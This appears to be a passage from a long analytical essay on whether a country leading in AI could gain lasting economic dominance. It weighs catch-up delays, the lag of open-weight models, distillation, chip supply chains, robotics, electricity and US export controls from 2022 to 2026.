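GDP will be a late and noisy guide to AI's effect on growth. A single revision raised the American growth figure for the third quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, a change more than twice as large as AI's whole effect on growth by 2030 in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues find that their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, and recommend watching what drives the divergence, such as how many tasks AI can do and how many firms use it.

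They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of people's work and that firms used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. That share would have to double every 28 months to reach the level in their modest scenario by 2030, every 14 months for the substantial scenario and every nine or ten for the extreme one. A year or two of data on AI use could therefore narrow the range of likely scenarios well before GDP data do.

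Rapid adoption in offices could produce a few years of fast growth, but sustained explosive growth would also have to show up in factories.

| Measure | Latest figure | What a move towards explosive growth would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of American business output | 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 | A fall of several points within a few years |
| American manufacturing output | Up 0.8% in a year | Doubling every year or two |
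| American manufacturing output per hour | Down 0.1% in a year | Rapid growth as robots replace workers |
| Chinese output of industrial robots | Up 29% in a year, a doubling time of 2.7 years | Each doubling faster than the last |

The labour share is the least reliable of these, since it also falls when profits rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Robot production is more informative, but people still build the robots, so rapid growth from a small base could slow if factories run short of workers or parts. A more direct sign would be a large rise in the value American factories produce each year per dollar of buildings and equipment, which is now 48 cents.

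## How quickly followers copy a leader

If growth became explosive in one country, its share of world output would depend on how long the others took to start growing the same way. They could invent the new machines themselves, but copying is usually cheaper and faster.

### What a delay costs

As in Davidson's argument, a leader *L* years ahead on the same growth path produces 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much as its follower if output doubles every *D* years. The table gives this ratio for two countries that start at the same size.

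| Doubling time | Follower one month behind | Six months behind | Three years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 2.6 years (30% growth) | 1.02 | 1.14 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 69 billion |

At today's growth rates, a six-month delay in copying the leader gives it an advantage of 1 percent, which is too small to notice. If output doubled every year, the same delay would give the leader a 41 percent advantage, and if output doubled every month, the leader's economy would be 64 times as large as a follower's.

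The two largest figures don't account for physical limits. A follower that hasn't started automating is still at its original size, so the leader's advantage can't exceed the factor by which its own economy has grown. If land and energy allow hundredfold growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the ratio between the two economies can't go much above 100.

Counting the delay in doublings of output is more useful than counting it in years. A leader that starts with 25 percent of world output reaches 90 percent only if everyone else is nearly five doublings behind, and 99 percent only if they are more than eight behind. If output doubles every year, those delays are about five and eight years. If the delay is seven months, output would have to double about every six weeks for the leader to reach 90 percent.

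The gap closes again once the leader stops growing. Suppose the leader doubles its output every year for seven years, reaches 128 times its original size and then hits a limit. A follower doubling at the same rate but three years behind has grown 16-fold by then, and it catches up in year ten.

All this assumes that the delay stays fixed, which is the part people disagree about. In Davidson's example, the leader starts 50 percent larger than its rival, and the delay stays at 14 years while growth speeds up. But if copying sped up as much as growth, the delay would shrink to about seven months by the time output doubled every year, and the leader would still be only 50 percent larger.

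### Britain's failed secrecy

Britain tried to keep its early industrial lead by law. In the eighteenth century Parliament banned skilled artisans from taking their trades abroad and banned exports of textile machinery. It lifted the first ban in 1824 but didn't fully lift the second until 1843.

Neither ban worked for long. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs and left for the United States in 1789. He helped set up a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island, roughly 20 years after Richard Arkwright opened the first such mill in England. William Cockerill, another English mechanic, built textile machines in what is now Belgium. By the end of the nineteenth century the American economy was larger than the British one.

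Although the bans failed, copying still took a long time, and Britain's share of world output rose a great deal in the meantime. The 20-year delay did little harm to followers because the British economy was growing by only 1 or 2 percent a year, which adds up to between 22 and 49 percent over 20 years. If output had doubled every year, it would have grown about a millionfold over the same period, or as far as physical limits allowed.

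### Countries that caught up and countries that didn't

In the twentieth century Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States by adopting techniques that already existed. By 2022, according to a chart in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Japan and South Korea had reached most of the American level of income per person, China about a third and India roughly an eighth.

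These cases show that followers can gain on a leader that grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, but they are weaker evidence about one that grows by 30 percent. China's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, one of the fastest long expansions on record, and a country growing at that pace would still fall behind such a leader. To keep up, followers would have to copy whatever made the leader grow so fast, and they would have to do so much sooner than China copied the assembly line.

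Many countries haven't caught up at all. In 1800 income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). New techniques eventually reached Mali, but by then Britain was using newer ones.

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri have measured such delays for 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. Technologies now arrive in poor countries much sooner than they used to. The internet reached them about six years after it reached rich countries, and the delay for personal computers and mobile phones was six to eight years. However, the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries use a technology once they have it has been widening. Smartphones, which are far cheaper than automated factories, took about 15 years to reach half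 the population of Sub-Saharan Africa.

### Why wide use may matter more than invention

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also centres on the distinction between having a technology and using it widely. Ding argues that when a technology can improve almost every industry, as electricity can, the advantage goes to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, which takes decades. For these general-purpose technologies, he rejects the common view that countries rise by inventing the most important new industry of their time and keeping its profits.

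Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the day, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because American firms in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and American schools trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could install and adapt them. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. It didn't, and Ding attributes this partly to the wider spread of computing in the American economy.

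If Ding is right, the first country to build AI that can do all work could lose its lead to a country that adopts it sooner. In the delay formula, *L* is then the time between adoption by the leader's firms and adoption by the follower's. Slow adoption at home shortens the lead, as does fast adoption abroad. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, which would favour America.

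The evidence comes from only a few cases, and in all of them firms needed people with the right training. AI that could do an engineer's job would supply much of that expertise, so a country with few engineers might adopt AI faster than it adopted electricity. The country would still need money for the machines, a reliable power supply and managers willing to reorganise their firms around AI.

### A model of late adoption

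Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has tried to estimate what late adoption would cost developing countries. Its model treats the economy as a set of tasks, of which machines do a share *f* and people do the rest:

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1−*f*))^(1−*f*)

Here *K* is capital and *L* is labour (not the delay). Each group of tasks gets an equal part of the capital or labour available to it. As AI improves, *f* rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Growth speeds up as *f* rises and reaches 18 percent a year under full automation.

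Developing countries follow the same curve some years later. Machines cost them more, because they pay higher interest rates and often lack good electricity and internet connections, and machines save them less, because wages are low. The length of the delay depends on how big this disadvantage is and how fast machines become cheaper:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

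If machines are ten times less attractive relative to labour in one country than in another, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years, because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings. Coefficient Giving's central guess is also about ten years, based mainly on Comin and Mestieri's measurements.

In the central scenario, automation at the frontier takes 15 years. After 25 years, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted at the same time as the frontier. Most of this gap follows directly from the delay, since ten years of growth at 18 percent multiplies output by 5.2. The lost income has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, or roughly 11 years of current world output. Each year cut from the delay is worth $42.6 trillion.

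What happens to the gap after that depends on growth.

| Growth after the first 25 years | Gap between frontier and developing countries |
|---|---|
| Stays high everywhere | Stays at about fivefold |
| Returns to normal | Closes, because followers get their boost later |
| Keeps accelerating | Keeps widening |
| Faster in developing countries | Closes while growth is still high |

Coefficient Giving hopes for the last of these but doesn't count on it. Poor countries can copy ideas for free but would have to buy robots and power stations.

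Coefficient Giving assumes that every country eventually completes the same adoption curve, but accepts that this is probably too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting electricity or computers. The few that reached the frontier usually began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and spent the proceeds on machines. If robots make those goods for less, poor countries can no longer catch up this way. But AI could make up for missing skills, for example by helping a Nigerian firm run a chemical plant without enough chemical engineers. And if robots work poorly and AI automates only office work, poor countries could specialise in the physical work that remains.

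The model has a more basic limitation as evidence about supremacy, because it covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries but leaves out China. Coefficient Giving counts China as part of the frontier because it is already automating its factories quickly. At the average income the model uses, $4,200, the people it covers produce only about a fifth of world output. If their output fell to a fifth of what it would have been while all other countries kept pace with one another, a leader's share of world output would rise only from 25 percent to about 30 percent.

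Coefficient Giving's formula gives a much shorter delay for China than the 24 years in the simulation by Benzell and colleagues, where machines never become cheap relative to other goods. If machines cost the same in both countries and their cost halved every three years, the simulation's initial fivefold wage gap would delay China by only seven years. Even a seven-year delay, at 18 percent growth, would leave China's economy less than a third of the size it would otherwise have been.

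### How far behind rival AI models are

Current delays for AI models themselves are much shorter than that. The easiest delay to measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models that companies sell access to. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months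 behind at launch.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, and Britain's AI Security Institute adds another in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general abilities, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
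| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general abilities, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

The gap between open models and the leading closed models shows no clear trend. AISI found it narrowing in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI put open models' general lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap tends to widen and narrow in cycles. On the research firm SemiAnalysis's combined score for four tests, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. Open models then gained ground, fell behind again when OpenAI released stronger models, and had almost caught up by December 2024, when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

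The true lag could be longer than any of these figures. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at real work. A country with a good model still needs enough chips to run it and machines for it to control.

Even so, a lag of three to seven months is much shorter than the lag a leader would need to become dominant. If the same lag applied to the whole economy and output doubled every year, the leader's output would be 19 to 50 percent higher than that of a rival that had started at the same size.

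### How methods spread between AI companies

Chinese AI companies have kept this close with much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far copying can make up for a gap of that size.

Researchers spread what they know when they talk to friends at other companies or change jobs. Others work out a method from what its inventors have published. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power. Investing in an idea is also much less risky once a company knows that a rival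 has made it work.

Competitors can also learn from the model itself by asking it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, and about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of another model, DeepSeek-R1. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, not far below R1's 79.8 percent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent, so the model being trained has to be reasonably large.

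Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The newsletter Interconnects credits Kimi K3 to Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training, and judges that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. These accounts could both be true, because the documents show how widely Chinese developers use distillation but not how much worse their models would be without it.

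Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Hiring and published research also help the leaders, who can outbid followers for staff and read their papers. Copying also takes time. If a new training run lasts three months, a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still be three months behind.

That three-month floor is harmless now, but it would be less so in an economy that doubled every month and so grew eightfold in three. Epoch AI also points out that companies with more computing power can run more AI researchers, so the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. It says this effect may be noticeable today and expects it to grow within a few years.

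### Why copying might stay fast

In Forethought's essay, Davidson expects fast copying because most of the workers and factories the leader's AI could direct are abroad. For example, American AI would tell German workers how to use their existing machines to build better ones, including robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, and so on. Production could therefore grow abroad without the leader losing any secrets. If only one American company owned the AI, it might take most of the profit, but if several competed for German customers, the Germans might keep most of it.

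Each sale would also teach the buyers something, since German firms could take a robot apart and learn from it. If the leader's government banned such sales, its companies would lose a lot of revenue and Chinese companies might take the customers instead. (Such controls need a good deal of coordination, which is a subject of its own.)

Followers can learn a lot even from an announcement. When OpenAI presented o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better the more computing it used to answer a question. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

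### Why copying might fall behind

Kokotajlo (2019) made the opposing argument before Davidson's essay, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. It supposed that AI would speed up progress to between 10 and 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution. A lead of a few months or years would then be worth as much as a lead of decades once was. Spying and leaks would speed up much less, because they would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb.

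Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals come up with ten a year, they need three years to catch up. If AI lets the rivals come up with 100 a year, they need less than four months. When everyone speeds up, a lead measured in time shrinks unless the leader keeps many more secrets.

That correction depends on the followers speeding up too. In comments on Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that they might not. Suppose human engineers need two years to buy a new product, take it apart and learn to make it. A leader progressing at 100 times the normal pace would make 200 years' worth of ordinary progress in that time, so the copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. According to another comment, people might never be able to understand some of the products.

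Automation would also cut off some of the ways methods now spread. A laboratory run by AI has no researchers who might gossip or move to a rival, and no place for a human spy. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be much easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people, and thinks the leader's better AI would also protect it from hackers.

Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that followers had always learned more from products and publications than from spies. The more important reply was that followers would have AI too. An engineer who copies a product is designing it with extra clues, so if AI makes design 100 times as fast, it would probably speed up copying at least as much.

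Kokotajlo answered that the followers' AI would be months out of date, and that months could matter enormously while AI was improving itself. Davidson largely accepted this, and roughly estimated that a six-month lead at that stage could be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much more capable. Germany might then be unable to keep up by using Chinese AI.

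However, software can't keep improving that fast forever. Once it slows down, followers get AI about as good as the leader's, and the outcome then depends on how far the leader has built up its factories. Kokotajlo thinks AI and industry will grow in overlapping periods, so that the leader will already own more than half of the capital that matters by the time the others have good AI. Davidson doubts that factories and robots would be doubling every three months or less so early.

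Under the delay formula, a six-month lead multiplies the leader's output relative to its followers' by 64 if factories double every month. If they double once a year, as Binder and Davidson both estimate for the first stage of full automation, the relative gain is 41 percent, and a leader that began with a quarter of world output would end up with less than a third. Kokotajlo's position requires either much faster doubling or a lead of several years, and there is little evidence for either at present. It could become more plausible if AI improved slowly enough for robots to get much better first, because factories could then multiply quickly once the AI arrived.

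The leader would itself have to copy ASML's technology if it wanted to manage without the company's lithography machines. Davidson points out that much of what ASML knows is in its engineers' heads or on computers with no internet connection, so even very capable AI might need many months to catch up. ASML could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-placed AI company instead. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would avoid this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or going to its suppliers.

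The number of leading AI companies could matter as much as the speed of copying. If two American companies had equally good AI, Davidson expects each would sell it to foreign firms for almost any purpose, including research that amounted to copying American products. Followers would then get the leading AI without delay. A single leading company that had made most of the new inventions itself would have a strong incentive to refuse to sell its AI for copying them.

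## Which countries hold the models, chips, factories and energy

A leader that refuses to sell its AI abroad must do without what foreigners would have traded for it. Full automation needs good AI models, chips to run them, robots, factories to build the robots, and electricity for all of it. The United States leads in models and computing power, and China in factories, robots and electricity. Both still depend on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea that control steps in chipmaking.

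### Computing power and the money behind it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If Epoch AI's shares apply to that total, the United States has the equivalent of about 12 million H100s and China just under 2 million.

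Those numbers give a rough idea of how many digital workers each country could run if the software were good enough. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which matches the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu use for a human brain, and it can run around the clock. America's chips could then do the work of about 54 million people, nearly a third of its labour force. China's could do the work of about 8 million, or 1 percent of its 725 million workers. The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the sevenfold gap between the countries doesn't depend on it.

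The size of the American lead over China in AI investment depends on which spending is counted. Shimabukuro (2026), citing Stanford's index, reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times the Chinese total. That measure mostly covers money that AI companies raise from investors, and leaves out much of what large firms spend from their own earnings. Patterson and Mallaby, in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, compare spending on data centres and equipment in 2026. They put it at $700 to $800 billion for American companies, just over $150 billion for Chinese companies and perhaps $60 billion for the Chinese government. On those figures, the United States spends between three and four times as much as China.

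Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, a much smaller gap than the one in computing. China may be ahead in staff, with about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers working for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones.

### The chip supply chain

An advanced AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. *AI's Economic Winners*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes many of the steps. It is by Rebecca Patterson, a senior fellow there, and is adapted from a July 2026 book chapter.

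| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States), whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power |
| Making them | TSMC (Taiwan), which makes almost every leading AI chip |
| Printing the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines |
| Light-sensitive and heat-resistant materials | Japan, with about 90% of world production |
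| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), the largest makers |
| Rare earths | China, which dominates mining and processing |

The American attempt to expand domestic chipmaking shows how slowly these positions change. The United States began offering TSMC incentives to build in Arizona in 2020, and the company has committed $165 billion to as many as six plants there. Even so, CFR expects the American share of leading-edge chip manufacturing to reach only about 28 percent by 2032.

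China has further to go. Epoch AI expects Huawei, its main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will by then have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing methods by stacking circuits in layers, but the first AI chip to use this technique is not due until 2030.

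A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both China and the United States, but Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as America's.

### Factories, robots and electricity

China leads in physical production. In 2024 it produced roughly 28 percent of the world's manufacturing output and the United States about 17 percent, according to the World Bank. The gap in new robots is far wider. The table uses data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and in a Chinese-language Xinhua article.

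| | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| World | Over 600,000 | +11% |

China installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots, more than nine times as many as the United States. Chinese firms made 55 percent of the robots installed in China, and foreign suppliers made the rest. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations in the European Union fell by 11 percent. About 2 million of the world's 5 million working industrial robots are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

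Relative to its workforce, China is less automated than these totals suggest. The Robot Report lists 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, and also ranks the United States above China. The Chinese figure is low because the country has about 120 million factory workers. China therefore has many more jobs left to automate, but it also has the factories to put the robots in.

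Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, most of them in China. Denain and Rivière point out that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers sit in the same industrial clusters, which lets them improve parts much faster than their scattered Japanese competitors. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have already undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, selling basic models for around $1,600.

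The IFR expects the Chinese market for industrial robots to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, which is not explosive growth.

China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it built about 430 gigawatts of new generating capacity, while the United States built about 50. Solar power made up the largest share of this new capacity in both countries, so these figures overstate the gain in steady supply. American data centres also face growing local opposition, and some state governments have resisted new ones.

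### Why no country can yet go it alone

Patterson declines to name a single economic winner. The CFR assessment calls the United States and China "clear winners with critical vulnerabilities". The United States depends on Chinese minerals and is short of energy and construction workers, while China lacks the most advanced chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan gain from their hold on the chip supply chain. Europe and India could gain mostly by using AI that others develop, although India has few data centres and its electricity grid needs heavy investment.

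Patterson gives as much weight to using AI as to building it. A Microsoft report ranked the United States 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. If Ding is right that wide use matters more than invention, this ranking is a bad sign for the United States. But the share of people who use a chatbot is a poor measure of how quickly a country could automate its factories.

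In the conversation with Mallaby, Patterson said it was premature to assume that the United States would gain most from AI, or even that it would keep leading its development. The written assessment concludes that no country can win economically on its own. That describes today's supply chains well, but it is less clear that it would hold after full automation, when machines might rebuild a missing industry in years instead of decades.

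A group of allies comes closer than any single country to holding all of these. Forethought estimates that the United States and its allies produce just over half of world output at market exchange rates. Davidson's list of those allies leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, which would add roughly two percentage points. A bloc that included them would control every step in the chip table except rare earths, but it would not have China's factories.

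### If the leader in AI is short of factories

Suppose the United States develops AI and robots that can do all work, and China cannot match them for several years. The United States would still have the same factories and power stations it has today, though it could build more at home or buy from abroad.

Binder models the first option in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*. The table gives the results for American electricity output after full automation, with factories running day and night. Electricity is the essential industry that expands most slowly.

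| Share of output saved | Delay before new capital works | Years to double | Years to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | Over 10 |

China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which would need 4.3 years in the fastest case to double its supply and reach China's present level. If Chinese supply grew by 5 percent a year in the meantime, the United States would catch up after about five years. Its AI models are currently seven months ahead of China's, and after seven months most of what it had started to build would barely have begun working. Its lead in AI would have to last eight or nine times as long for it to catch up in electricity.

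America's existing wealth would not shorten this by much. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it is housing, offices, shops and hospitals. Binder finds that converting or scrapping these to build factories would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and the rest would make poor factories.

Importing extra machine tools, robots and solar panels could help the country more, but Binder's calculation does not count this gain because it holds net exports fixed. Germany, Japan and South Korea could supply some of this equipment, but their industries are also small next to China's. Together, the United States, Japan and Germany installed about 100,000 industrial robots in 2025, less than a third of the Chinese total.

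The sellers would also want something in return, and the most valuable thing the United States could offer is access to its AI. As in Davidson's German example, this trade would make the leader richer but also help others to automate.

### If the leader in industry gets AI later

Now suppose China gets equally good AI, but later. It starts with twice as much electricity, so it can stay ahead in total output if the delay is short. If both economies later double every *D* years, the delay formula gives the American head start needed to cancel a starting disadvantage of *R* to 1:

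*L* = *D* × log₂(*R*)

With *R* at 2, the United States needs a head start of exactly one doubling time, which is 12 months if output doubles every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, which allows for better use of equipment and cheaper production methods, gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. At that rate, a seven-month lead would be about enough.

But this assumes that both countries convert their economies to rapid growth equally quickly, and China would probably be faster. Its economy is already closer than America's to the mix of heavy industries that rapid growth requires, and Chinese firms build factories much faster than Western ones. Once the conversion is complete, China would have no obvious advantage, because *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* finds similar maximum growth rates across rich industrial countries.

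Binder finds that when half of output is saved, cutting the building time from a year to six months brings the first doubling of output forward by 18 months. If China could build that much faster than the United States, the United States would need a lead of about two and a half years instead of one, assuming output later doubled every year.

China is short of chips. Even with excellent models, its factories could not run themselves without enough computing power to direct the robots. China would need about seven times as much computing power to match what the United States has today, which would take about 20 months if its supply grew at the recent world rate of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests it would take longer unless China could buy or smuggle chips from abroad. In the meantime, China could use AI to direct some of its millions of factory workers, as in the opening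 stage of an industrial explosion.

These delays are similar in length and uncertain enough that either country could end up ahead. China's advantage in factories would matter most if chips became plentiful or robots needed little computing power, and America's advantage in chips if the chip shortage lasted for years.

### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

In a podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill raised the possibility that authoritarian states have a structural advantage in building up industry. In March, Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI on Forethought's *ForeCast*.

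An authoritarian government may have an advantage because it can hold down consumption and put more of the country's output into factories. China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. In Binder's table, raising the saving rate from 30 to 50 percent makes the first doubling of electricity come a year sooner and the second nearly two years sooner. Beyond about 70 percent, extra saving makes no difference, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

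Such a government can also override people who object to a power station or data centre near their homes. In Binder's model, cutting the building delay by six months is worth more than the extra saving. China's advantage here comes only partly from its form of government, because skilled builders and nearby suppliers also speed up construction.

Democracies have built very fast when they had a strong enough reason. After mobilisation in the Second World War, American tank production grew 4.5-fold a year and Soviet tank production grew 1.9-fold a year, according to Denain and Rivière. The comparison is skewed in favour of the United States, which started from a much smaller base and was not fighting an invasion, but it still shows that an elected government can redirect a whole economy towards heavy industry.

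Central planning has a weakness that advanced AI might not fix. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that advanced AI might work out how to use resources well without prices, but that even very capable AI might struggle to discover what prices reveal about what people want and what they would accept in exchange. This matters more once planners have to decide what to produce with a country's new capacity than while the country is still building steel plants and power stations, when planners know roughly what is needed.

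An authoritarian government might not automate as fast as it could. Patterson notes that Chinese courts and officials have already told companies to balance automation against protecting jobs.

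## What it would take to make a lead permanent

A country could get ahead through a few good years of AI research. To stay ahead, it would have to keep its technology from spreading, maintain the same policy for years and prevent other states from stopping it. Its advantage would also have to last after rapid growth ends, when followers would be trying to catch up with a leader that was no longer advancing quickly.

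### Keeping technology at home

Chips are the easiest thing to withhold. Only a few companies make them, and a buyer who takes one apart still lacks the machines to make another. Models are harder to protect. Customers can distil them by training their own models on the outputs, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) fit on a few hard drives, so a single theft can give a rival the whole model. Know-how also spreads through robots, machine tools and engineers who change jobs.

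One way round this, raised in Davidson's Forethought essay, would be for American companies to sell their AI abroad but instruct it not to help foreign customers copy American products. That would work only while customers had no other AI good enough to do the copying, and open models are only months behind the leading ones.

A complete ban on foreign sales would be very expensive. Three quarters of world output comes from outside the United States, so most of the AI companies' potential customers are there. Companies would also resist because they would bear the whole cost and get little of the benefit. Suppose a sale earns a company $1 billion but costs the country $5 billion in future advantage. If the company's owners bear a hundredth of that loss, they are still $950 million better off selling. If the company refuses, a competitor may make the sale anyway.

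### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Current export controls cover a small part of what a leader would need to withhold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In 2023 the Bureau tightened the rules to close such loopholes, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes.

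The United States has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China, then allowed them again a few months later.

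In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened export controls further, moving sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers have to show that American customers won't wait longer as a result, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. Shipments of each product to China can't exceed half of those to American customers.

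Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, and the latest rule is aimed at this. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports particular concern about data centres in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
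- Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, with an exception for American companies.

The same rule formally abolished a January 2025 control on model weights that the government had never enforced. The United States can restrict models, and Binder notes that it briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But as of December 2026, its lasting controls are on chips and chipmaking equipment, and it has nothing comparable for robots or ordinary factory machinery.

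### Whether the controls slowed China

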